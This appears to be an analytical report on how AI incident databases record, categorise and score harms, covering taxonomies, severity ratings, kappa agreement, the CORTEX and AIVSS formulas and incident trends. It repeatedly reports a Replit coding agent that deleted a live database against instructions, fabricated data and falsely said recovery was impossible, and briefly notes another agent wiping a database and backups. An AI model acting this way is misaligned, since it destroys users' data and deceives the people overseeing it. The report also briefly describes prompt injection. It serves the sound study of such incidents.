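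Some harms do not divide neatly into separate incidents, so excluding every composite would go too far. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the tension between treating this as one incident and treating the harm to each family as its own. AIID uses a single record. Some harms to society, such as those from a recommendation system that spreads claims of election fraud, may not be visible in any individual. Databases should keep composites but mark them as such, with the period and the estimated number of people affected, so that analysts can leave them out when counting events.

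### Stating what nobody knows

Even careful editing leaves some gaps in an incident record. Paeth and colleagues argue that compulsory reporting would not close them all either, because logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and a customer may have modified the system in ways its developer never saw.

Claiming that an AI system caused a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. The Dutch authorities would probably have accused some of the same families without the algorithm, but no record can show which ones.

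Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Where they knew both dates, the database's date was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of the incidents it was at least 485 days later. They date incidents known only by year to 1 January, which inflates the count for every first quarter. The order in which a database adds its records doesn't solve the problem either. AIID assigned IDs to 101 new incidents between August and October 2025, but Atherton (2025) notes that some had surfaced late or waited for processing.

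**System.** AIID's title for the warehouse case names a robot as the cause, while the official investigation referred to "an automated machine". Allmendinger and colleagues record the machine's maker as unknown. It is hard to tell from the articles whether the machine used AI in any meaningful sense.

An editor can at least record these doubts in a form that others can use. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, one of those applied to AIID, annotators mark each technical finding as "known" or "potential" and store the supporting passage with their reasoning. Later editors can upgrade or downgrade a finding when new evidence arrives. Allmendinger and colleagues add a field for the precision of a date (day, month or year) and a "no later than" label for harm that was already under way when someone first noticed it.

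For the invented case of the man on blood thinners who took ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice, a record along these lines might read:

| Field | Entry | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | One man in hospital with internal bleeding | Known | All three articles |
| Date harm began | 14 March 2026 | No later than; precise to the day | Hospital admission, article 1 |
| System | The chatbot's name; model version unknown | Known in part | Articles 1 and 2 |
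| Cause | He followed the chatbot's advice | Potential | His own account, article 2; no chat log |

An analyst can then report incident totals with and without the "potential" cases. If the total rises only when those cases are included, the apparent increase may come from looser attribution.

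## How should incidents be sorted into categories?

Counting scams separately from medical errors requires labeling each incident record. Several taxonomies exist for this, and they group the same incidents differently because they classify different aspects of an incident.

### One incident under four taxonomies

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It also produced fake data and wrongly claimed that the deletion couldn't be undone, which delayed recovery. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives.

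| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Label for the Replit incident |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the harm, whether it was intended, and when it arose | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | The kind of risk, in 7 domains and 24 subdomains | Domain 7, AI system safety, failures and limitations; subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness |
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | The harm and who suffered it | Tangible harm that occurred: a business lost data |
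| EU AI Act | How strictly the law regulates this use of AI | Probably minimal risk |

For this incident, AIID publishes only the MIT labels, which a language model assigned. The CSET and EU labels follow from the definitions in those schemes.

Both MIT taxonomies come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from published frameworks. The causal taxonomy is simple, but its three parts are not equally useful. Timing separates very few incidents, since 958 of 988 that the AI Incident Database shows with these labels arose after deployment. The other six domains in the domain taxonomy are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms.

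CSET's annotators must identify four things before they call an event an AI harm: someone who was harmed, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour (summarized in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Tangible harm is observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm, such as a demeaning stereotype, is usually harder to observe and often depends on social norms.

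The EU's tiers classify uses of AI, not incidents. The European Commission distinguishes banned practices such as social scoring, high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, uses subject to transparency duties, and everything else. Coding assistants are not among its high-risk examples, and one that deletes a customer's database stays in the same tier. The tier is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a system has done. *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) reports that self-help therapy chatbots also fall outside the high-risk list, although they have caused documented deaths in Europe.

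### What each design choice costs

An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause, while an insurer mainly needs to know the loss. Causes are harder to label because news reports often omit them. Some incidents have no technical cause. Paeth and colleagues note that the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which covers technical failures, is a poor fit for malicious deepfakes, where the system did what its user wanted. Harm categories fit more incidents, but "financial loss" would group a voice-cloning scam with a deleted database, which need different remedies.

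The MIT domain taxonomy mixes causes with results. "Malicious actors" describes a cause and "misinformation" a result, so some incidents fit two categories. A sexual deepfake of a child could go under the category for fraud and targeted manipulation, which includes making sexual imagery, or the one for toxic content, which includes child sexual abuse material. Sidhu and colleagues group this taxonomy with those that classify harm, but Simon Mylius, who built the MIT AI Incident Tracker, disagrees. The tracker uses a language model to label AIID's records. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explains that he added separate harm categories because the domains had none for physical harm or financial loss.

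A database can use more than one taxonomy. Sidhu and colleagues argue that competing taxonomies do less damage than competing legal definitions, because only the definitions determine someone's obligations. But applying several taxonomies takes more labour. When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, AIID had more than 750 incidents, of which people had labelled 214 under CSET's taxonomy and 188 under Goals, Methods, and Failures.

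The tracker assigns each incident a single domain. For the Replit incident, the label "lack of capability or robustness" leaves out the agent's false statement about recovery, which might interest a researcher studying deception. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, also allows only one individual harm per incident. In one case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The paper codes the incident as loss of life, so a count of psychological harms would leave him out.

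Single labels also make shares misleading, because the shares must add up to 100%. In an earlier version of the tracker, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*. The other domains' combined share had to shrink, even if the number of their incidents grew. Allowing several labels per incident avoids this, but the category counts then add up to more than the number of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests a compromise in which the model scores each category's relevance to an incident.

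Broad categories hide differences between incidents, while narrow ones hold few cases and make raters more likely to disagree. Jiao and colleagues started with broad categories from earlier taxonomies and tried them on a subset of incidents. They then added narrower categories where the existing ones missed something important, mainly for sexualization, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) similarly organizes 66 harm types under stable upper levels and lets new subclasses be added below them. This keeps upper-level totals comparable over time, but a new kind of harm has to fit under an existing upper-level category.

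Companies can see from a fixed list of categories what the law requires of them, but the list can leave out a harm. In March 2026 the European Commission told a lawmaker that the AI Act's bans did not cover sexual deepfakes (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). Legislators then added a ban on systems that make such images without consent and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply (European Parliament, *AI Act*). An "other" category can take new cases immediately, but it can end up holding most of the data. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents in "other".

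Category systems differ in who may revise them. Changing the EU's bans took a vote in Parliament and the agreement of member states. The Commission must also review the lists regularly. It missed the August 2025 deadline for its first review and published the result in May 2026, with no amendments and a promise to monitor therapy chatbots. The team behind a research tracker can add a category at any time. *FLARE-AI* (2026), an open-source system for reporting AI flaws, lets anyone who adopts it extend its taxonomies or replace them with others. This suits an organization with unusual needs, but its data may no longer match anyone else's.

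### Why old records need new labels

The MIT tracker began with ten harm categories based on CSET's: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, violations of rights, harm to democratic norms, and privacy infringement. The June 2026 pilot study still used ten. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now has thirteen because it adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

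Suppose a database receives 100 incidents in 2025 and 100 in 2026, and 20 in each year involve psychological harm. The database introduces a category for psychological harm on 1 January 2026.

| Incidents labelled "psychological harm" | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old records keep their old labels | 0 | 20 |
| All records relabelled | 20 | 20 |

The first row looks like the start of an epidemic, although nothing has changed except the list of categories.

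MIT's team has applied the thirteen categories to every incident in AIID. It had also relabelled everything in June 2025, when it revised the tool and changed the severity scale, according to the AI Incident Tracker (2025). Replacing the language model also requires relabelling everything, since two models can label the same report differently. Mylius says that being able to relabel old data is one of his two main reasons for automating the work.

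Relabelling old incidents cannot recover details that the original reports left out. If journalists in 2018 rarely asked whether a victim was distressed, the relabelled data will still undercount psychological harm for that year. A database should keep each old label, with its date and the version of the taxonomy, so that analysts can reproduce an earlier chart and see how much of a change in the counts came from revising the taxonomy.

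For legal tiers, recording both the tier under the rules at the time of the incident and the tier under current rules is useful. A 2024 incident involving an app that "undresses" people in photographs fell outside the AI Act's bans, but the same app would fall under them now. The earlier version of the tracker put 3% of incidents in the "unacceptable" tier, and relabelling could raise that share even with no new incidents.

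### Can a policymaker find incidents that harmed workers?

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested whether AIM and AIID could answer a policymaker's question about AI and work in the United States. AIM's only relevant label for the people affected, "workers", returned 600 incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. But the label covered both people whose work AI had replaced or changed and people who build AI systems, two groups with very different problems.

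AIID had no such filter, so Ledford searched the text of the reports on its 721 incidents for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". This found 126 incidents, and after reading them he judged that 57 concerned AI's effects on labour. No single term would have been enough. "Scheduling" matched only six incidents, all of them relevant. "Workplace" matched the most relevant incidents, 22, but also 15 irrelevant ones. The 57 may still be incomplete, because the search could not find incidents whose reports used none of the seven terms.

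Ledford concludes that neither database is detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive labour policy. The data date from August 2024, before the OECD replaced AIM's classifier, so the result for AIM may be out of date. But the underlying problem remains, because harms to workers fall under several of the usual categories. A recruiting tool that ranks women lower counts as discrimination, and a warehouse robot that injures someone counts as a safety failure. MIT's subdomain for inequality and employment quality would miss both if each incident had only one label. Adding a separate field for who was harmed, with more detail than "workers", would identify these incidents more reliably than adding another category of harm.

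### Recording how an agent failed

The second test concerns AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) argues that general databases do not consistently record what an engineer needs to know about an agent's failure. The registry's 487 records have fields for how independently the agent acted, what triggered the event, what safeguards existed and whether anyone suffered real harm. The registry classifies the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but was working on a task its user had delegated.

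These fields let researchers compare incidents with evaluations. In 92 of the records, something went wrong without any attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm. Harmless failures seldom become public, so this does not mean that most such failures do damage. Kumar and colleagues then examined InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database on its own initiative.

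That is a good argument for the fields, but they are hard to fill. The sources do not show which tools the agent could access in any of the 487 records, or whether safeguards worked in 390 of them. The trigger is listed as "other" in 113 records. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry emphasizes. Still, the gaps come from the public reports, so a neutral registry would have them too.

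### What the categories miss

Some harms never become an incident that can be labeled. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its harm scale rates individual incidents and so does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job displacement. AIM could record the job cuts at Barclays because the bank's plans made the news. If a thousand small firms each decide not to replace a departing translator, those decisions may never be announced or reported. Employment statistics are a better source for tracking such losses, and Ledford suggests that methods from epidemiology may suit harms to workers better than incident reporting does.

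Jiao and colleagues try to capture wider effects by giving each incident a second label for harm to the population. This label is useful for a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used an app to make fake nude images of classmates who had never used it. But a label on one incident cannot measure how far such images have spread or how many girls now avoid posting photographs.

A broad existing category can also hide a new kind of risk. The Replit incident falls under subdomain 7.3, which covers almost any system that performs unreliably and held 253 of the 261 incidents in its domain in AIID's count. The subdomain's share of all incidents fell between 2021 and 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, so a chart of subdomain shares would have shown a decline just as coding agents began deleting live data. In April 2026 another agent deleted the entire database and all the backups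 of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Searching for similar text does not reliably reveal such a pattern. For the Replit incident, AIID's automatic comparison returns a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. A human editor found a much better match in a Google coding tool that had deleted a user's files the same month. A simple query could find all three deletions if incident records had fields for the type of agent, the action and whether an attacker was involved.

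Other methods can identify incidents that fit their labels badly. Editors can read through the "other" category for repeated themes. The tracker has recorded ambiguities and alternative interpretations since June 2025, and relevance scores could help identify incidents that fit no category well. Analysts can also compare incidents with newly proposed risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the Repository added about 200 risk categories in December 2025, bringing the total to more than 1,700. That is far too many to use as labels, but analysts can use the list to decide what to look for.

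Most of these checks would probably have missed the Replit incident, because the label "lack of capability or robustness" describes it quite well. It is more dependable to have people read a sample of cases and note what the labels leave out, as Jiao and colleagues did when they built their categories. Database editors could repeat this every few months, starting with the largest categories.

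## How is severity scored, and do the scores agree?

A category such as "harm to health" covers both a stomach ache and a death, so a record also needs a severity score. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate every incident in AIID from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), separately for each type of harm. How useful these scores are depends on how well the model applies the scale and whether the scale is clear enough for anyone to apply consistently.

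### The scale and the pipeline that applies it

Each incident now gets thirteen severity ratings, one for each harm type. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, "negligible" can mean trivial harm or no reported harm of that type. The version exported in June 2026 had 30 scores for each of 1,498 incidents, three for each of ten harm types. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the three scores as direct harm, indirect harm, and harm inferred from the information about the incident.

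The MIT AI Risk Initiative based the original ten harm types on CSET's and added measurable criteria to make the ratings more objective. An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database illustrates how written criteria work. It has one definition per level for all kinds of harm, and the parts that concern physical harm are roughly these:

| Level | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience, easily remedied |
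| Minor | Limited damage to property or civil liberties, with no mention of injury |
| Moderate | People injured but not killed |
| Severe | A small number of people gravely injured or killed |
| Critical | Many people killed |

Raters may still disagree when they use these definitions. The man on blood thinners who was hospitalised with internal bleeding survived, so one rater might choose "moderate", while another might consider the injury grave and choose "severe". From "minor" upwards, the definitions also include harm that nearly occurred, so an incident that nearly killed someone can score as high as a death.

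According to Mylius, the tracker's pipeline in 2025 called the language model twice for each incident. The first call summarized the reports, listed the harms and assigned the categories. The second rated severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to errors. As a result, the severity rating left out any harm that the first call missed. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision so that people could trace mistakes.

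Spot-checks at the time suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. Differences were more common for harm types that depend on a report's wording than for those that depend on quantities. This is consistent with CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which describes data on tangible harm as less noisy than data on intangible harm.

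### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially if both give most incidents the same score. *Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for this, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of incidents that the first rater scored i and the second scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

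Suppose raters A and B score ten incidents from 1 to 3:

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| A gives 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The raters agree on six incidents, differ by one point on three and by two points on one. The observed disagreement is 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7. The expected disagreement for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 10 and multiplied by the weight. For "A gives 1, B gives 3", this is 6 × 2 / 10 × 4 = 4.8. The sum over all cells is 12.6, so kappa is 1 − 7/12.6 = 0.44. If B had given the most disputed incident a 2 instead of a 3, the raters would still agree on six of ten, but kappa would be 0.63.

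Kappa can be very low when nearly all scores are the same, even if raters usually agree. Suppose raters A and B score 100 items. Both give 94 of them a 1, only A gives a 2 to three others, and only B gives a 2 to the last three. They agree 94% of the time, yet kappa is −0.03, because raters who give so many 1s would agree about as often by chance. This matters for the tracker because most incidents involve only a few types of harm. MIT's *Harm Severity* noted that only one incident had scored above 1 for direct environmental damage.

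### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested the tracker on ten incidents, one from each of its seven risk domains and another from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and rated them independently, using the same instructions as the language models and no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one set of labels. The researchers compared the labels from eight language models with this set on five taxonomies: harm severity, EU AI Act risk level, and MIT's causal, domain and subdomain taxonomies.

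Before their discussion, the reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31 on severity (100 ratings, ten per incident) and 0.56 on EU risk level. By a common rule of thumb, 0.31 is "fair" agreement and 0.56 is "moderate".

Several models scored above 0.31 on severity, with Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 furthest ahead. On EU risk level, half of the eight models had a negative kappa, meaning that they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. These were GPT 5.2, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and even Gemma 3 27B, which had been among the best on severity. The other three taxonomies have no natural order, so the researchers counted exact matches. Every model beat the human baseline on the causal taxonomy, and most were close to it on domains. On subdomains, some models fell short by about one incident.

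The researchers then tried to fix the EU ratings. They had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, particularly where a model had disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

They also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it repeated its own rating. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, with an average of 94%, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, with 69%. Haiku's severity scores were still among the closest to the consensus, so a model can be close to the consensus on average and still rate the same incident differently from one run to the next. A consistent model may also be repeating the same mistakes.

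### Are the models as good as the experts?

The pilot doesn't establish the MIT researchers' conclusion that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline, mainly because it compared the models with a consensus and the humans with each other. The Loss of Control Observatory's test of its scoring model has the same problem.

A simple case shows how much that can matter. Suppose the question is yes or no, each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Suppose also that their discussion always produces the right answer. A model that is right 70% of the time then agrees with the consensus 70% of the time and beats the 68% human baseline, although it is worse than either reviewer. Real discussions are less reliable, but the comparison is still biased in the model's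 favor. A fairer test would be whether the model agrees with each reviewer's original ratings as closely as the reviewers agree with each other.

The result for EU risk level has another problem. The researchers measured the improvement on the same ten incidents they had used to clarify the instructions, and they picked the best of several combinations of model and instructions. The new instructions may not help Opus 4.6 apply the EU's tiers to other incidents. With only ten incidents, one changed label also moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points.

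The experts' agreement on severity, 0.31, is easy to match, and matching it doesn't make a severity score correct. The figure may be low partly because many of the scores were 1s, and partly because the reports were thin or the criteria vague. On EU risk level, where the experts agreed more, half the models did worse than chance until the researchers changed the instructions.

The pilot's researchers acknowledge its small sample and plan a larger study, with some human-reviewed incidents kept aside for testing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still lists the article on that study as forthcoming, and advises readers to treat trends in the tracker as indicative. For now, the scores are good enough for finding serious incidents to read about, but a small year-to-year rise in average severity could easily be an artefact.

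One inexpensive safeguard is to use several models and send the cases where they disagree to a person. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models classify 6,639 incidents independently and treated their agreement as a sign of confidence. Comparing models this way finds ambiguous cases but not mistakes that all the models share. The four models that were below chance in MIT's pilot came from three different companies, so shared mistakes are a real possibility.

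### Why averages of severity scores mislead

Suppose four incidents score 1, 1, 1 and 5 in one month, and four score 2 each in the next. The mean is 2 in both months, although only the first month had a catastrophe.

The scores are *ordinal*, meaning they put incidents in order without saying how far apart they are. Any other increasing numbers would work equally well as labels. If the five levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the first month would average 4.75 and the second 2. If they were numbered 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5, the first month would average 2 and the second 3. So the choice of numbers determines which month looks worse. Like averaging the 1-to-5 scores, quadratic weighted kappa treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

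Averaging across harm types is even worse. An incident that scores 5 for one type and 1 for the other nine has a mean of 1.4. When the tracker went from ten types to thirteen, that mean would have fallen to 1.3 if the new types also scored 1, even though the harm was the same. Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same across harm types, so a 4 for privacy may be less serious than a 4 for physical harm.

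It is better to publish the number of incidents at each severity level. The tracker also lets users select incidents in which any type of harm exceeded a chosen threshold, and MIT's *incident view* can sort incidents by their highest score. Both methods avoid averages. They still treat a 4 for privacy like a 4 for physical harm, but this matters little when the result is just a list of incidents to read.

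Giudici and colleagues use a different statistic, a version of the Gini index that economists use for inequality, to measure how concentrated the ratings for each type of harm are. Environmental harm is among the most concentrated, along with harm to infrastructure, property, people's bodies and democracy. This doesn't mean these harms are the most severe, because if almost every incident is negligible for the environment, the ratings are concentrated at the bottom of the scale.

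### CORTEX, a weighted risk score

Some schemes combine severity with other factors in a single number. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 AIID incidents by hand into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. One group is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a model then follows as an instruction. Each group has a likelihood L from 0 to 5, based on how many of the incidents belong to it, and an impact I from 1 to 5. The score is:

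U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

The other five terms range from 0 to 1. C stands for how sensitive the setting is, G for the level of oversight the system requires, T for technical exposure, E for public reach, and R for the risk that remains after safeguards. For a general-purpose public chatbot, the paper sets C at 0.70, G at 0.75, T at 0.60, E at 0.70 and R at 0.60.

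Prompt injection has L = 5 and I = 4, so U = 1 − e^(−2.4) = 0.909. This contributes 0.35 × 0.909 = 0.318 to the score. The other five terms contribute 0.438, for a total of 0.756, which falls in CORTEX's "high" band (0.70 to 0.84).

Those five terms describe the chatbot rather than the vulnerability, so they add the same 0.438 to all 29 groups, and L × I alone determines which group ranks first. They also limit scores to between 0.438, for a group with a likelihood of zero, and 0.770. For this chatbot, no vulnerability can be rated "critical" (0.85 or more) or "minimal" (below 0.30).

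The formula is also most sensitive among the lesser risks, which is the opposite of what Muhammad and colleagues intend. They want high likelihood and high impact together to raise the score disproportionately, but U rises by 0.25 when L × I goes from 5 to 10 and by only 0.04 when it goes from 20 to 25.

Little evidence supports the weights. The paper describes the defaults as a balanced profile for general-purpose systems, allows organizations to set their own by expert judgement or other methods, and leaves alternative sets to future work. Scores typically vary by about 0.01 in its simulations, but these make small changes to the inputs and keep the weights fixed. Different weights can change a rating. If U had a weight of 0.60 and the other weights shrank in proportion, "lack of monitoring" would fall from 0.543 (moderate) to 0.450 (low). Justifying one set of weights over another would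 require checking whether the vulnerabilities with higher scores go on to cause more harm.

### AIVSS, a vulnerability score for AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the version described here in March 2026. It starts from CVSS, the standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of a software vulnerability, and adds an uplift for what an agent could do with the flaw:

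Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + Uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but F is 6.5. With T at 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1, which moves the flaw from "low" to "high". OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the original flaw. That advice would be sensible even if the score were 6.

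The exact score depends on a debatable rating. OWASP gives this assistant a 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goals. But under OWASP's rubric, a 1 is for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code, and a 0.5 is for those that can change only their prompts or settings. A 0.5 seems to fit better and would reduce the final score to 6.7, which is "medium".

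The mitigation factor affects scores even more. With strong mitigation, no score can exceed 6.7, so no flaw can be rated "high", however dangerous it is. OWASP's example of an agent misusing its tools would drop from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4, which is supposed to be the minimum.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, that nobody should average them, and that differences within a severity band mean nothing. This is good advice, but the AIVSS formula itself adds up ten ordinal ratings, treating half a point of memory as equal to half a point of autonomy. It also pushes scores closer together. Of OWASP's ten examples, CVSS alone rates three "critical", while AIVSS rates seven "critical" and the other three "high". These examples assume no effective mitigation, but a team facing all ten would learn less from AIVSS than from CVSS about what to fix first.

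OWASP describes the 0.67 for strong mitigation as a starting value agreed by the framework's designers, to be adjusted as organizations report results. When OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they ranked access control violations as the most severe of the ten risks, with unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals close behind. Yet goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten examples. Each example is only one scenario, so this doesn't refute the formula, but the survey hardly supports it either.

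CORTEX and AIVSS can also give similar weaknesses different scores. CORTEX puts "lack of monitoring" among its five lowest groups, with a likelihood of 1 out of 5, because it found only 12 such incidents. AIVSS gives missing logs 8.3, or "high". The scores differ partly because CORTEX was scoring a chatbot and AIVSS a group of agents working in parallel. They also differ because CORTEX bases likelihood on incident counts, which AIVSS does not use. News outlets rarely report missing logs, so a likelihood based on incident counts will almost always be low.

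## Does a rising incident count mean a rising risk?

The number of recorded AI incidents also rises when people use AI systems more or when a larger share of the harm is recorded in a database, so a rising count doesn't prove that the danger is growing. Anyone who treats it as proof relies on incident counts much as CORTEX does.

### Three factors in one number

The count for any period is a product:

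Recorded count = reporting rate × exposure × harm rate

Exposure times harm rate gives the actual number of harms. The reporting rate is the share of those harms that reach the database. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations (exposure) | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million conversations (harm rate) | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
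| Actual harms | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms recorded (reporting rate) | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded count | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The incident count has tripled and total harm has grown by half, although each conversation is only half as dangerous as before. The developer could fairly call the chatbot safer even if a hospital is right to complain that it has more patients.

The changes also multiply: 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. A constant reporting rate cancels out, so a database that consistently misses 95% of harms still shows the right trend in total harm. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods instead of trusting the count from either one. But reporting rates often change, for instance after a famous lawsuit or a new reporting law. Even with a perfect count of harms, calculating the harm rate requires an estimate of exposure.

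### What the OECD's media counts show

Recorded incident counts have risen. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, AIID recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

However, incidents have not risen as a share of AI news. In a January 2026 conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was increasing but their rate relative to all AI-related events was stable. By December, the OECD was reporting on its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* web page that the share had fallen.

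Using incidents and hazards as a share of all AI events is a reasonable way to correct for general media interest in AI. If newspapers write three times as much about AI, they will probably also report more of its failures. But the share corrects poorly for exposure, because much AI news has nothing to do with anyone using AI. AIM records about 10 incidents or hazards among 1,000 AI events a day. An extra 500 events a day about AI companies' stock prices would cut the share from 1% to 0.67% without making anyone safer.

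The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies the same kind of measure within AIM. It sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes are gaining share of coverage, some come and go, and some are losing share. A theme that is losing share may still be growing in absolute numbers if the others are growing faster.

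The numerator has problems too. Six of the nine entries AIM listed for 2 December 2026 were hazards, and five of those were warnings, including Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction and the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes. A chart that combines incidents and hazards will therefore rise when public figures voice more concern, even if the systems' behaviour hasn't changed. The OECD is also still relabelling entries from before AIM changed its classifier in November 2024. Until it finishes, a line from 2022 to 2025 will combine counts from two different classifiers.

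Growing attention alone could explain the rise in the OECD's figures. It is less likely to explain the rise in the Loss of Control Observatory's figures, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that incidents grew much faster than the wider set of posts they came from.

Incident counts could be divided by the share of firms that use AI instead of by news volume. OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* reports that this share rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Comparing that rise with AIID's 55% increase in incidents between 2024 and 2025 wouldn't show that AI is becoming safer, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or robots run the whole warehouse. Many of AIID's incidents, such as deepfakes, also don't involve a firm's use of AI.

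Abraham and colleagues model how a risk moves through phases, using a separate measure for each type of system as an input. For self-driving vehicles, they use the miles driven autonomously in California. For deepfakes, they use the stars given to open-source deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and give older stars less weight. Stars are a weak proxy because one person with the software can make thousands of images, but they at least relate to the harm. The model accounts for public attention separately, using Google search trends.

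Miles driven, conversations and deepfakes can't be added into one measure of exposure to AI, so it makes sense to calculate harm rates for particular harms but not for AI as a whole.

### The monitoring question

Mengesha and colleagues therefore begin with a narrow question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for four parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk, which can be people, vehicles or conversations.
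- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period of observation.

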